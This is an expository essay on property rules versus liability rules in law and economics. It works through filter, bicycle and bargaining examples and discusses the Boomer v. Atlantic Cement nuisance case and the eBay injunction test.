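A pollution tax, which the polluter pays to the state, works in much the same way. Kaplow and Shavell grouped such taxes with liability rules and many forms of regulation with property rules. In the filter example, a tax of $100 on every factory that emits smoke leaves the choice to the owner and costs society $75, just as damages of $100 do. A regulation that requires every factory to have a filter is equivalent to a ban and costs $100. To match the tax, a regulator would have to find out which filters cost less than $100 and require only those.

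In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) pointed out that a tax requires the state to estimate expected harm, whereas liability only requires injurers to pay for harm that occurs. An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for each factory. Suppose the factories with filter costs below $100 stand in empty countryside and do no harm, while the rest stand in towns and do $200 of harm each. Average harm is still $100. If officials know only this average and charge every smoking factory $100, the harmless factories install filters, while the harmful ones pay the tax and keep smoking. The cost per factory is $125, which is worse than under a ban or free permission. If owners pay for actual harm instead, only the factories in towns install filters, and the cost per factory is $75.

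The tax has an advantage if injurers can escape suit. Suppose the factories face successful claims for only 60 percent of the harm they do. Liability alone then costs society $91 in this example, because some owners in towns no longer find a filter worth installing. The best tax to add is $40, the part of the average harm for which nobody successfully sues, and it lowers the cost to $83. This agrees with Shavell's general result that the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for missing suits.

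Shavell suggested in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* that such comparisons help to explain why liability is more common than corrective taxes, except in controlling pollution. The state can rarely design a tax that reflects everything that affects the risk. But if smoke does a little harm to each of thousands of people, few of them are likely to sue.

### Why nobody may take a bicycle for a fee

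The case for using damages for smoke might extend to possessions. Hylton gives an example in which a bicycle has a market price of $75. Half of owners value their bicycle at $85 and half at $65. Half of potential takers value a bicycle at $100 and half at $25. If takers must pay $75 in damages, only those who value a bicycle at $100 will take one. On average, each taking moves a bicycle from an owner who values it at $75 to a taker who values it at $100. When nobody can bargain, a ban on taking would prevent these gains.

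Kaplow and Shavell nevertheless favoured property rules for possessions, because if the law allowed such takings, people would waste money on carrying them out and preventing them. An owner who values her bicycle at $85 loses $10 if somebody takes it for $75, so if she were sure it would be taken, she would spend up to $10 on a lock to prevent that. The taker gains $25 and would spend up to $25 on defeating the lock. Together they could waste $35 on a transfer that is worth only $15. Hylton reports a similar argument by Posner, who expected people to put too much effort into taking property and protecting it. Henry Smith (2004), in *Property and Property Rules*, added that property rules deter opportunists and save the cost of finding out what things are worth.

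Smoke causes less of this waste because a factory owner gains nothing by getting smoke into his neighbour's house, so he will not pay to defeat her window seals. A bicycle taker wants the bicycle itself and can choose which one to take. Suppose bicycles in good condition are worth $100 to everyone and worn ones $50, but courts cannot tell them apart afterwards and always award the average value, $75. Takers will choose the good ones and make $25 each time without putting any bicycle to better use.

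Owners could also retaliate by taking their property back. Kaplow and Shavell object that two people could go on seizing the same car from each other, but they assume that the fee stays the same. *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* proposes giving each side in turn an option to take the thing back at a higher price. If the fee starts at $75 and rises by $10 each time, the takings stop once the fee exceeds what the person who last lost the car would pay. This can improve efficiency, but each round takes time and effort, and a court must enforce every payment.

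Their other objection was that an owner would have to pay off one taker after another. Bar-Gill and Persico (2016), in *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights*, replied that anyone who takes the asset will then face the next taker, which makes taking it less attractive. In their example, an asset lasts for two periods. It is worth 10 per period to its owner, Jill, 8 to Jack, who may take it in the first period, and 7 to Tom, who may take it in the second. Damages are only 3.

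Suppose whoever owns the asset can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Tom would gain 4 by taking it in the second period, so the owner pays him 4 to stay away. That period is therefore worth 6 to Jill if she still has the asset, but only 4 to Jack if he has taken it. Jack would gain 9 by taking it in the first period (8 for that period plus 4 for the next, minus 3 in damages). Jill pays him 9 to stay away, which leaves her with 7 over the two periods, more than the 3 she would receive in damages if she let him take it. If Jack could keep the asset undisturbed for both periods, he would gain 13 by taking it, and paying him off would leave Jill with only 3.

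Similarly, the maker of a branded drug whose patent might not survive a court challenge may pay a maker of generic copies to stay out of the market. Bar-Gill and Persico list a 2008 deal that delayed generic competition to AstraZeneca's Nexium by 6.1 years.

Their result weakens Kaplow and Shavell's objection but does not remove it. The result holds only if bargaining is cheap and the state enforces both the damages and the promises to stay away. It also fails if the people who value their possessions most are much more likely than others to lose them, or receive much lower damages. Even when it holds, Jill spends 13 to keep an asset worth 20 to her, which gives her less reason to acquire or make such things.

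Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Property Law* (2003) illustrates how taking what people produce affects their work. A person gains 10 from what she produces in her first hour and loses 6 in effort. A second hour adds 8 and takes 7 in effort, and a third adds 6 and takes 9, so she works for two hours. If others take half of what she makes, the first hour brings her only 5, so she does not work. The takers in this example pay nothing. If they had to pay what her output was worth to her, she would still work for two hours. The example therefore supports protecting her output, but it does not show whether she needs a veto. Bar-Gill and Persico found that either a property rule or a liability rule can give better incentives to invest.

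Ayres and Goldbart, in *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, objected that Kaplow and Shavell had compared property rules with badly chosen damages, and argued that courts could set damages to encourage only efficient takings, even if several people might take the same thing. For bicycles, courts might set damages well above the market price, so that only someone with an unusually strong need would take one. But the higher the damages, the more the rule resembles a property rule, which Bar-Gill and Persico treat as a liability rule with infinite damages.

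## What happens when the parties can bargain

Damages did better than a ban in the factory example because the owner and his neighbours could not trade. When parties can trade, the usual advice in law and economics is to prefer property rules. Ayres and Talley (1995), in *Solomonic Bargaining*, cite Posner's version, which is that if bargaining is easy, the law should give an owner a nearly absolute right, so that anyone who wants the property must make her an offer. Applied to risk, this would give a veto to the only neighbour of an explosives store, but leave a city downwind of a refinery with damages. Krier and Schwab thought later writers had turned Calabresi and Melamed's more tentative discussion into a dogma.

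### When both sides know everything

Coase's reasoning about the straying cattle also applies to damages. Suppose the factory has one neighbour, its smoke does her $100 of harm, and both she and the owner know that a filter would cost him $60. He installs the filter whether the court bans the smoke, awards her damages of $100, or gives her no remedy, in which case she pays him to install it.

A mistaken award does not change this. If the court sets damages at $40, the owner would rather pay them than spend $60 on a filter. The neighbour would then be left with an uncompensated loss of $60, so she will offer him between $20 and $60 to install the filter. If the filter costs $140, the smoke continues under every rule, and only the payments differ.

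Kaplow and Shavell concluded that property rules and liability rules are equally efficient if bargaining is perfect. This conflicts with the textbook advice to favor property rules, because the parties would reach a bargain under either rule.

### When each side hides what it knows

The owner usually knows what a filter would cost him, while the neighbour has to guess. He has a reason to exaggerate the cost if she is paying for the filter, and to understate it if he is buying her consent to the smoke, so some worthwhile deals fail. Kaplow and Shavell found that under these conditions neither property rules nor liability rules are always more efficient.

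In the factory example, suppose the neighbour knows only that the filter is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $200, and that she can make one final offer. If the court bans the smoke, she can sell her consent. At a price p, she gains p − 100 if the owner accepts, which he does with probability (200 − p)/200. Her expected gain is highest at a price of $150. Owners whose filters cost between $100 and $150 refuse and install them, even though the smoke would do less harm than the filter costs. If the owner instead owes accurate damages of $100, he installs the filter only if it costs less than the harm, without any deal.

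Now suppose the smoke does $180 of harm and the court awards only $40. The neighbour's best offer is to pay $50 toward a filter. Owners accept if their filter costs $90 or less, because installing it also saves them the $40 in damages. Under a ban, she would ask $190 to allow the smoke, and nearly all owners would install filters instead, which is the efficient outcome.

| Harm and rule | No bargaining | One offer by the neighbour | Perfect bargaining |
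|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm of $100, ban** | $100 | $81.25 | $75 |
| **Harm of $100, damages of $100** | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| **Harm of $180, ban** | $100 | $99.25 | $99 |
| **Harm of $180, damages of $40** | $148 | $119.25 | $99 |

The figures are average costs to society, including filters and remaining harm. Damages are better in the first pair and the ban is better in the second, although the neighbour bargains equally well in both. So even when a risk falls on one or two people who can talk to the person who creates it, the court still needs some idea of how large the harm is compared with the cost of preventing it, and how accurately it can set damages, to choose a rule.

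### Splitting the entitlement

Ayres and Talley argued that hidden information can itself be a reason to use damages. Under a liability rule, the nominal owner holds only part of the entitlement, because someone else has an option to take the whole at a fixed price. The title of their paper, "Solomonic Bargaining", refers to King Solomon, who found out which of two women was a child's mother by proposing to cut the child in half.

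Suppose a taker can take an entitlement by paying its owner $50 in damages. One owner values the entitlement at $90, and the taker values it at $60. If they make no deal, he takes it and gains $10, and she is left with $50. If she pays him $15 to stay away, he gains $15 and she keeps the entitlement, which leaves her with a net value of $75. Another owner values the entitlement at only $10, and a different taker values it at $30. He will not pay $50 for it, but both gain if she sells it to him for $25.

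An owner would pay to keep the entitlement only if she values it at more than $50, and would sell it for less than $50 only if she values it at less than that. The kind of deal she proposes therefore reveals whether she values it at more or less than $50. Under a property rule, she doesn't need to pay the taker to keep the entitlement. She can only offer to sell it, so she has a reason to exaggerate how much she values it.

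The signal depends on both sides knowing the amount of damages in advance. If courts matched the award to each owner's actual loss, a taker who did not know an owner's loss would not know how much he would have to pay, and the owner could exploit his uncertainty. Ayres and Talley therefore favoured fixed awards, contrary to the common view that damages should match the victim's loss as closely as possible. They acknowledged that the signal sorts owners into only two groups, and that a liability rule can give takers more reason to lie.

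To test the idea, Ayres and Talley built a model in which owners' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and takers value the entitlement at either $40 or $60. The owner announces which kind of deal she wants, and the taker makes one final offer. If the entitlement always went to whoever valued it more, it would be worth $63 on average. Without bargaining, a property rule yields an average of $50, because the owner always keeps the entitlement. A liability rule with damages of $50 yields $55, because takers who value the entitlement at $60 take it. With bargaining, the property rule yields $59.75, and they found that the liability rule yields more.

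The game has several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In one, both types of taker offer to buy for $32.50 or to stay away for $17.50. Owners whose valuation is below $15 sell, and those whose valuation is above $85 pay the taker to stay away. The average value is about $59.88, roughly 13 cents more than under the property rule. The parties also make deals more often, in 30 percent of cases instead of 25 percent.

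Kaplow and Shavell replied that the example shows the opposite of what Ayres and Talley claimed. Bargaining adds $9.75 to the value under the property rule. It can add no more than $8 under the liability rule, where the value is $55 without bargaining and cannot exceed $63, and it adds less than $5 in the equilibrium just described. Half of the apparent extra bargaining under the liability rule also does not change who ends up with the entitlement. Some owners sell to a $60 taker who would have taken it anyway, and others pay off a $40 taker who would never have taken it.

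Kaplow and Shavell thought the liability rule produced more welfare when bargaining was imperfect because it produced more without any bargaining. Suppose that without bargaining, a liability rule would produce $90 of welfare and a property rule $70, while perfect bargaining would bring both to $100. If the parties complete half of the worthwhile deals, the liability rule reaches $95 and the property rule $85. Bargaining adds $15 under the property rule and only $5 under the liability rule, but the property rule still produces less. They called this pattern only a guess about what usually happens.

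Ayres and Talley, in *Distinguishing between Consensual and Nonconsensual Advantages of Liability Rules*, conceded that their original example had not separated the benefits of better bargaining from the head start. They still argued that a liability rule might improve bargaining, and pointed out that even this modest claim contradicts Posner's view that property rules must be better when transaction costs are low. Their example refutes that view, but it is weak evidence that fixed damages make people bargain more honestly to any useful extent.

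*Modular Liability Rules* (Avraham, 2004) later proposed combining options so that a court could use what both sides know. In one version, a resident may force the polluter to buy the right to the air at a set price, and the polluter may then sell it back.

The signal that Ayres and Talley described would help little against a risk to a whole city, because free-riding would stop residents from buying out a factory owner's option to pollute, just as it stops them from buying clean air under rule 3. Rose (1997), in *The Shadow of 'The Cathedral'*, argued that accident law was the example that really shaped Calabresi and Melamed's analysis, although they discussed pollution far more. If so, their case for damages fits strangers in a road accident better than two neighbours who can negotiate.

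### Owners who value a thing above its market price

Hylton defended the textbook advice even for cases where bargaining always works. He reused his example of $75 bicycles, which owners value at $85 or $65 and takers value at $100 or $25, but this time he assumed that everyone can negotiate at no cost and knows what everyone else would pay.

Under a property rule, the $100 takers buy bicycles, paying between $85 and $100 to the $85 owners and between $65 and $100 to the $65 owners. Under a liability rule with damages of $75, a $100 taker gains $25 by taking a bicycle from an $85 owner. Since the owner would receive $75 in damages, she would pay at most $10 to stop him, so he takes it. He buys from a $65 owner at a price between $65 and $75. The $100 takers end up with the bicycles under either rule, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies.

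The owner who values her bicycle at $85, however, has lost $10. Her subjective valuation, what the bicycle is worth to her, may reflect memories of learning to ride it. A property rule would have protected that value, as with the inherited watch. Hylton argued that leaving it unprotected has costs that Kaplow and Shavell missed in their comparison.

Court costs can make the average gain smaller under the liability rule than under the property rule. Suppose going to court costs $10 whenever someone takes a bicycle and the owner claims damages. Under the property rule, the average transfer creates a gain of $25. Under the liability rule, the gain is $5 when a taker takes the bicycle from an owner who values it at $85 (100 − 85 − 10) and $35 when he buys it from an owner who values it at $65, so the average is $20.

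This calculation relies on Hylton's assumption that the state pays the court costs. If the taker and the owner each paid $5, the taker would gain $20 from taking the bicycle and the owner would end up with $70. Both would do at least as well if he bought it from her for anything between $70 and $80. People who bargain perfectly would make that deal and stay out of court. They would save the $10 in court costs, but the owner would still give up something worth $85 to her for no more than $80.

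His second argument is therefore stronger. Owners who expect to lose part of what they value will maintain their bicycles less, and they will waste money on locks while takers waste money on ways to defeat them. Hylton called these "denormalization" costs. If they are X per taking, the average gain under the liability rule is 25 − X/2, since half of the transfers are takings. Any positive X makes the property rule better. This argument is close to Kaplow and Shavell's own reason for protecting possessions with property rules, but Hylton used it to restore Calabresi and Melamed's general conclusion.

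Even owners who value a bicycle at exactly $75 can lose under a liability rule. If each side would bear $5 in court costs, no taker will pay more than $80, because he could take the bicycle and pay $75 in damages plus his court costs. Under a property rule the price could be anything up to $100. Hylton pointed out that people invest partly in the hope of sharing the gains from a sale. A homeowner might plant a garden that adds nothing to the market price of her house, hoping a buyer who loves gardens will come along. If that buyer could take the house at its market price, the homeowner would get nothing for the garden.

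When hidden information makes bargaining unreliable, Hylton compared the gains lost from failed deals under a property rule with the costs of litigation, lost investment and protective spending under a liability rule. If a failed deal would have benefited each party by $20, they lose $40 between them. If a liability rule would cost $100, the property rule is still better. The comparison can also favour a liability rule, and he thought this explained why the state may buy land compulsorily and why courts often award damages in nuisance cases. Labour law instead keeps a property rule and requires the two sides to bargain.

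Serious physical injury is a stronger example of subjective value than a bicycle. Hylton thought that negligence awards for such injuries were probably far below what most victims would demand to let someone injure them. His argument supports giving a veto to one identifiable neighbour who faces such an injury, but not to each of a million people exposed to the same activity, because he accepted that a liability rule is better when people cannot bargain and some injurers gain more than their victims lose.

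### What it costs to set damages

Hylton's court could set damages easily because the price of a bicycle is easy to look up. Krier and Schwab asked what happens when setting damages is as hard for the court as reaching a deal is for the parties. They credited the economist Mitchell Polinsky with first seeing the difficulty. Suppose pollution does $120,000 of harm and the polluter could prevent it for $100,000. If the court mistakenly sets damages at $90,000 and the parties cannot bargain afterwards, the polluter will pollute and pay the damages, although he should have prevented the harm.

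The conventional advice is to use property rules if transaction costs are low and liability rules otherwise. It comes with a second piece of advice, which is to use liability rules if the court can set damages accurately and property rules otherwise. When bargaining and valuation are both difficult, the two conflict, because a judge would choose liability rules under the first and property rules under the second. Krier and Schwab thought that this was the usual situation, and that the same circumstances often cause both difficulties.

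When only two neighbours are involved, each can deal only with the other, which economists call bilateral monopoly. Both have reason to hide what they would accept, and if they can hide it from each other, they can also hide it from a judge. If the facts are known, the judge can value the harm, but the parties can also bargain more easily. When thousands of residents are involved, hold-outs and free-riders obstruct a deal, but to compensate everyone fully, a court would have to work out how much the pollution harmed each of them.

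Courts avoid much of that work by using market values, as the court did for a cement plant's neighbours in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*. The resulting errors may not cancel out because, as Posner observed, someone who values her property below the market price will usually sell it. In Hylton's example, owners who value their bicycles at $65 would tend to sell, leaving mostly those who value them at $85. If a million people each value what they lose at $85 and a court awards each $75, the injurer pays $10 million too little.

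Kaplow and Shavell preferred damages even if a court could award only the average of three equally likely levels of harm, such as $500, $1,000 and $1,500. Krier and Schwab asked how a judge would discover those levels and their probabilities. Their objection is serious for an unusual harm to a single household. It is weaker for a common injury to thousands of people, because a court can learn from earlier cases, though there are few such cases for a rare disaster.

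Richard Epstein argued in *A Clear View of the Cathedral* (1997), which Hylton summarises, that property rules are generally better except where there are hold-outs or a bilateral monopoly. These exceptions cover many cases of risk. Hold-outs arise when a factory endangers thousands of people, and a bilateral monopoly arises when it endangers one neighbour who cannot easily move. Epstein's general preference for property rules is therefore easier to apply to goods that people can buy elsewhere.

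Henry Smith argued in *Property and Property Rules* that people spend time and money finding out what property is worth, and that a property rule lets them keep the reward. A prospector would have little reason to look for oil if anyone could take his land by paying what it was worth before he found any. A resident who objects to living beside a chemical plant has usually made no comparable discovery, so Smith's argument gives her less support than Hylton's, which is based on how much she values her safety.

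### Whether people bargain after a judgment

All of these models assume that people will trade if they can agree on a price. The twenty lawsuits described earlier, in which nobody bargained after judgment, come from *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?* (Farnsworth 1999). The lawyers reported enmity and a reluctance to sell rights, neither of which appears in a model where each side merely hides its valuation. Under the textbook rule, bargaining should have worked in most of these disputes, because the parties lived near each other and already had lawyers.

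The sample doesn't rule out some bargaining. Even if one in seven such pairs would normally negotiate, a random sample of twenty would include no negotiating pairs about 5 percent of the time. These were also cases that earlier negotiation had failed to resolve. Neighbours who could bargain may have done so long before a judge ruled. Ayres and Talley cite a 1970 finding that fewer than 5 percent of cases filed in the federal courts went to trial.

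Farnsworth's study examined what happened after a court granted or refused an injunction. It also did not compare the two kinds of rule, so it cannot show whether neighbours would have bargained more under damages. But it weakens the argument that a judge can safely grant an injunction to the wrong person and rely on the parties to correct the mistake.

The textbook writers Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen cited laboratory experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer to support the view that people cooperate more readily when their rights are clear. Ayres and Talley objected that the subjects in those experiments began bargaining only after the experimenters had settled who held the entitlement. The results therefore could not show whether people bargain better or worse while ownership is uncertain.

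Bargaining is harder in larger groups even if nobody is hostile. Posner suggested that the cost of a deal may grow with the number of links needed to connect everyone, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n people. Two people need one link, a thousand need 499,500, and a million need about 500 billion. An agent representing everyone would need far fewer links, but the residents would first have to appoint and pay the agent, and some would leave that to their neighbours.

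## Boomer v. Atlantic Cement: damages in place of an injunction

The Atlantic Cement Company needed a deal with only eight sets of neighbours, but under New York's usual rule any one of them could have closed its plant with an injunction. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, instead let the company keep polluting if it paid the neighbours for the lasting damage to their property. The case became a leading American example of a court replacing a property rule with a liability rule.

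### The plant and its neighbours

Atlantic Cement's plant was in the Hudson valley, about 11 miles south of Albany, and began production in September 1962. By the time of the appeal, the company had invested over $45 million in it and employed more than 300 people there. Its neighbours included the Kinleys, who owned a dairy farm of about 283 acres, and Oscar Boomer, who sold used car parts from a garage on about eight acres. In 1964 the neighbours sued for an injunction and damages, complaining of dust, smoke and vibration.

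In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1967), a New York trial court found that the plant's dust and blasting were a nuisance, even though the company had installed the most efficient dust controls available. But the judge refused an injunction because closing the plant would hurt the regional economy and deprive local schools of tax revenue.

The trial judge calculated the neighbours' losses in two ways. He valued their lost use of their properties at a combined $535 a month, or about $30,500 over the 57 months before trial. He also compared each property's value when the plant opened with its value at the time of trial. The total had fallen from $346,000 to $161,000, a permanent loss of $185,000. The Kinley farm accounted for $70,000 of this and the Boomer property for $12,500.

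The judge awarded only the past losses and $14,370 for damage to cars on the Boomers' land, so the neighbours could sue again if the dust continued. He gave the two sides 30 days to accept the permanent figures as a final settlement, but they did not agree.

### Why the court abandoned its rule

New York courts had long granted an injunction whenever a nuisance caused substantial damage, even if stopping it would cost far more. In *Whalen v. Union Bag & Paper Co.*, a pulp mill worth more than $1 million polluted a stream beside a farm. The farmer lost only about $100 a year, but the court enjoined the pollution and refused to weigh his loss against the mill owner's. Courts made an exception if the plaintiff had lost nothing, as when a power company raised the water level along somebody's bare, rocky bank.

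The cement company's neighbours had lost much more than $100 a year, so they were entitled to an injunction under *Whalen*. But all five judges who decided the appeal wanted to avoid closing the plant at once. The permanent damage was less than 0.5% of what the company had invested.

The court could have avoided immediate closure by granting an injunction but postponing it, perhaps for 18 months, to make the company find a way to control the dust. Judge Bergan, writing for a majority of four, rejected this. He thought better controls would depend on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not hurry. If nobody had found a solution after 18 months, the company would ask for more time, and a court would find it hard to close one plant when others had the same problem. Meanwhile, the threat of closure would press the company to buy off its neighbours.

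Bergan also argued that courts should not make air pollution policy while settling a private dispute, since policy depends on technical research, public health and regional controls. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar has challenged this view of courts, arguing that regulation may have owed its sophistication to earlier lawsuits (quoted in Schorr 2017, *Tort and environmental regulation*). If Kysar is right, a judge can contribute to pollution policy without designing all of it.

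The majority ordered the trial court to grant an injunction and lift it once the company paid permanent damages. New York courts had used the same remedy decades earlier for elevated railways that harmed neighbouring owners. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the remedy in Boomer is rule 2, because the neighbours could not refuse the money. But it protected them better than an ordinary damages award, because the company could not operate unless it paid, so they did not have to chase it for payment.

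The payment also created a servitude, which is a lasting burden on one person's land for another's benefit, such as a right of way. In effect, the company bought the right to keep sending dust over its neighbours' land. Neither the neighbours nor anyone who later bought the land could sue over the dust again. A buyer who knows about the servitude will offer less for the land, so the loss stays with the owner who received the damages.

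### Judge Jasen's dissent

Judge Jasen would have enjoined the dust unless the company controlled it within 18 months, though he did not want to drive the plant away either. He thought the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" by letting the company harm its neighbours for a fee. In Coleman and Kraus's terms, the majority treated payment as making the future dust legitimate, while Jasen thought the dust would remain wrongful even if the company paid for the damage.

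Jasen also objected that the order took property for private benefit. New York's constitution allowed compensated takings for public use and did not mention private use. The majority's precedents, he argued, concerned property that served the public, such as a gas plant and the elevated railways, whereas Atlantic ran its plant for profit. The same complaint appears in the title of a law review comment on the case, *Judicially Licensed Pollution: Condemnation of Private Property for Private Use*. Jasen's denial that the plant had any public benefit is less convincing, because the trial judge had found that closing it would cause great public hardship.

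His third objection was that a company that has already paid permanent damages has no reason to reduce the dust. Suppose a new filter costs $50,000 and would halve both the dust and the neighbours' losses. If the company installs it before the court fixes permanent damages, the award falls from $185,000 to $92,500, so the filter is worth buying. It is also worth buying if the neighbours can keep suing for $535 a month, because halving those losses saves $3,210 a year, which is worth $64,200 at an interest rate of 5 percent. But the company saves no money by installing the filter after it has paid for all future harm.

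Bergan argued that the risk of paying permanent damages would encourage cement companies to look for better controls. This is plausible for companies that have not yet paid, but Jasen's objection applies once a company has paid. Periodic damages, like those the trial judge allowed, would preserve the incentive but might require repeated lawsuits.

### What the neighbours could ask for

The choice of remedy made an enormous difference to the neighbours' bargaining position.

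| Remedy | What the company must do to keep operating | What an owner who refuses to settle can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate injunction**, the old rule | Buy the consent of every plaintiff | Close the plant |
| **Injunction after 18 months**, Jasen's choice | Control the dust in time or buy every plaintiff's consent | Close the plant after the deadline if the dust continues |
| **Damages for past losses**, the trial court's choice | Pay for losses as they occur, at first $535 a month | Sue again for later losses |
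| **Permanent damages**, the majority's choice | Pay once for past and future losses | Have the court set the price |

Suppose closing the plant would have cost the company the whole $45 million. Under an immediate injunction, any total payment between $185,000 and $45 million would have left both sides better off than closure. If all the other plaintiffs had settled for their assessed losses, the Boomers could have asked for up to $44.8 million for a loss of $12,500. Under the majority's order, the company had no reason to pay them more than it expected the court to award.

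The neighbours' power to hold out came mostly from money that the company had already spent. Jasen pointed out that the company knew in 1962 that people lived nearby and how its operations would probably affect them. Unlike a driver, who can't know whom he will hit, it could have negotiated with them in advance. If it had tried to buy their consent before choosing the site, it could have built elsewhere when they asked too much, so none of them could have demanded anything close to the value of a finished plant. An injunction would have encouraged other companies to negotiate before building, but it would also have given each neighbour a veto over a $45 million plant that was already built.

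### What the damages left out

The $185,000 measured how much less the plaintiffs' property would sell for. It left out any value the plaintiffs placed on their property above its market price, and it counted danger to their health only if that danger lowered the price. It included nothing for other people who breathed the dust.

Jasen cited congressional hearings that linked air pollution to lung cancer, emphysema, bronchitis and asthma, and a finding that fine particles were the most dangerous to human health. The majority replied that only these owners had sued, for damage to their property, and that public health agencies could still bring their own cases. The award was limited for that reason, so the comparison between $185,000 and $45 million left out part of the harm.

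If 10,000 other people had breathed the dust, each would have had to suffer about $4,500 of harm for the total to reach $45 million. But much smaller losses could have justified better controls. If each of the 10,000 suffered $200 of harm, a $1 million filter that halved all the losses would prevent $1 million of harm to the public and $92,500 to the plaintiffs, so it would be worth installing. But a company that owes damages only to the plaintiffs would not install it. The argument for damages in the factory example assumed that the owner paid for all the harm he did. Here the neighbours' damages would have to be combined with regulation, a tax or claims by everyone else harmed.

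### What happened after the appeal

The case returned to the trial court, which had to decide how much the company should pay. Four of the seven remaining cases settled in September 1970. *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1972), the New York Supreme Court's later decision, records that the Boomers and another couple, the Meilaks, also settled after a retrial in 1971, leaving only the Kinleys' case. The court removed its valuations for the two settled cases before publishing the decision.

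None of Farnsworth's twenty pairs of neighbours bargained after judgment, but most of the neighbours in Boomer did. One difference is that the Court of Appeals had decided who could force the transfer but had not set the price. Both sides could still gain by agreeing on a figure and avoiding more litigation, and the trial judge took part in the negotiations.

At the retrial, the Kinleys wanted $970,000, the Boomers $350,000 and the Meilaks $150,000. The first trial had put their permanent losses at $70,000, $12,500 and $14,000 respectively. The plaintiffs argued that the company should pay a "contract price", the amount it would have had to offer an unwilling seller. In effect, they wanted the price that a property rule would have produced, even though the Court of Appeals had denied them a veto.

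Boomer said that he had two young sons who would like to go into the salvage business, and that his figure covered the years until the younger one, then 11, retired. His valuation expert multiplied the market value by two or three, and agreed under cross-examination that he could also have used four or five, but not six or seven. Boomer may well have valued the business for his sons' sake, but a judge could not have told how much of his price reflected attachment and how much reflected the company's need. Judge Dunne called the contract price highly speculative and rejected the idea of punishing the company.

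Even ordinary market value was hard to establish. One of the company's experts thought the dust had reduced the value of the Kinley farm by $35,000, while the Kinleys' expert put the loss at $395,500. In *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1973), the New York Appellate Division, an intermediate appeal court, upheld awards of $140,000 in permanent damages and $35,000 for earlier losses. The permanent damages were twice the figure from the first trial.

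These disagreements support Krier and Schwab's point that a court may find valuation as difficult as the parties find bargaining. The errors probably did not affect whether the plant should stay open, since the three families together demanded $1.47 million, about 3 percent of what the company had invested. Errors of this size mattered much more to the families and could also affect whether the company would find it worthwhile to reduce the dust.

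The company told the retrial court that it had spent $1.6 million to reduce emissions. It had switched from coal to oil, added sprays to the system that carried stone from the quarry, and replaced one set of dust collectors with fibreglass bags. These changes give some support to Jasen's argument that improvements might be possible even though the plant already had the best equipment available. But the neighbours testified that conditions were no better. Savings on a $185,000 award could not have justified the expense on their own, so the company must have had other reasons, such as fear of larger claims or regulation.

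In *Atlantic Cement Co. v. Fidelity & Casualty Co.* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals held that Atlantic Cement's insurers had to reimburse the damages it had paid, because a policy exclusion for intentional harm did not apply. If insurers pay the damages and do not charge more for a dustier plant, liability gives the company less reason to control its dust.

### From Boomer to eBay

The United States Supreme Court later made injunctions harder to obtain in federal courts. *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) was a patent dispute. The lower court had followed a general rule that patent holders get an injunction against infringement except in unusual circumstances, which protected patents by a property rule. The Supreme Court replaced this presumption with a test that places four requirements on anyone who wants a permanent injunction:

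1. The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Remedies such as money damages cannot adequately compensate for it.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The third requirement of the *eBay* test calls for the comparison that the New York court had refused to make in *Whalen* and accepted in *Boomer*. In *Boomer*, however, the polluter had to pay damages before it could continue. The *eBay* test does not guarantee that the plaintiff will receive anything if a court refuses an injunction.

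Boudreaux (2025), in *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions*, argues that the Supreme Court invented this test while claiming to follow precedent. He thinks the Court confused permanent injunctions with preliminary ones, which only preserve the existing situation until a court decides the case. For a preliminary injunction, an injury is irreparable if the final judgment could not undo it. For a permanent injunction, the term traditionally meant an injury that money could not repair. Since the second requirement already covers whether money is adequate, Boudreaux argues, the first requirement, irreparable injury, has no clear meaning left. The Court also turned factors that had been balanced against each other into requirements that a plaintiff must each meet.

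He finds that some judges now treat "irreparable" as if it meant "significant". One federal court found that Maine had unlawfully allowed traps that caught endangered Canada lynx, but refused an injunction partly because the lynx usually recovered. Another court enjoined gillnet fishing because it might harm endangered right whales. In a dispute over an oil pipeline, a court decided that the risk of a spill was not irreparable harm, mainly because a large spill was unlikely. That reasoning makes irreparable harm especially hard to prove when an activity has a small chance of causing a disaster.

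Boudreaux discusses about a dozen cases but does not count outcomes systematically. His examples therefore show that courts disagree about the test, but not how often it changes the result. In two of the cases where the court refused an injunction, state authorities had already ordered or planned a cleanup, so the court was not simply letting the polluter continue.

Boudreaux's criticism is stronger when no other remedy exists. People who sue under environmental statutes usually want the violation to stop, and any penalties go to the government. If a court refuses an injunction and orders no payment, the violator can continue without compensating them. That outcome is closer to rule 3 than to the rule 2 remedy in *Boomer*. Boudreaux also objects that judges are overriding legislators' choices. He contrasts this with a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save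 the snail darter, a small fish, because Congress had given endangered species the highest priority.

He proposes that courts should normally enjoin any continuing violation of a statute. They could refuse if the plaintiff were guaranteed another remedy that made her whole, or if the activity served a compelling and long-term national interest and the violator could not easily comply. He admits that judges might stretch "national interest", but he would not let it cover purely private or local interests. If a cement plant like Atlantic's violated a clean air statute, its owner's investment and its local jobs would not be enough to prevent an injunction. The owner would have to show that money or some other remedy would make the plaintiffs whole.

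## Paying a hazardous actor to stop

Boomer and his neighbours received money and had to put up with the dust. A compensated injunction, rule 4 in Calabresi and Melamed's table, would instead have let them stop the dust if they paid the company what stopping cost it.

### How the order works

The law must first decide who may demand that the hazardous activity stop. Calabresi and Melamed considered two arrangements. In one, only the neighbours who join the demand have to pay. In the other, a single neighbour can make the demand, and everyone who benefits must contribute. They compared the rule to a partial compulsory purchase combined with a tax on those who gain from it.

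A court or agency then measures the polluter's loss. He may be able to avoid the harm by installing equipment, producing less or moving elsewhere, and Krier and Schwab count only the cheapest option. If a filter would cost a factory owner $300,000, moving would cost $500,000 and closing down would cost $900,000, his loss is $300,000. This amount does not depend on what he would have asked for or how much harm his smoke does.

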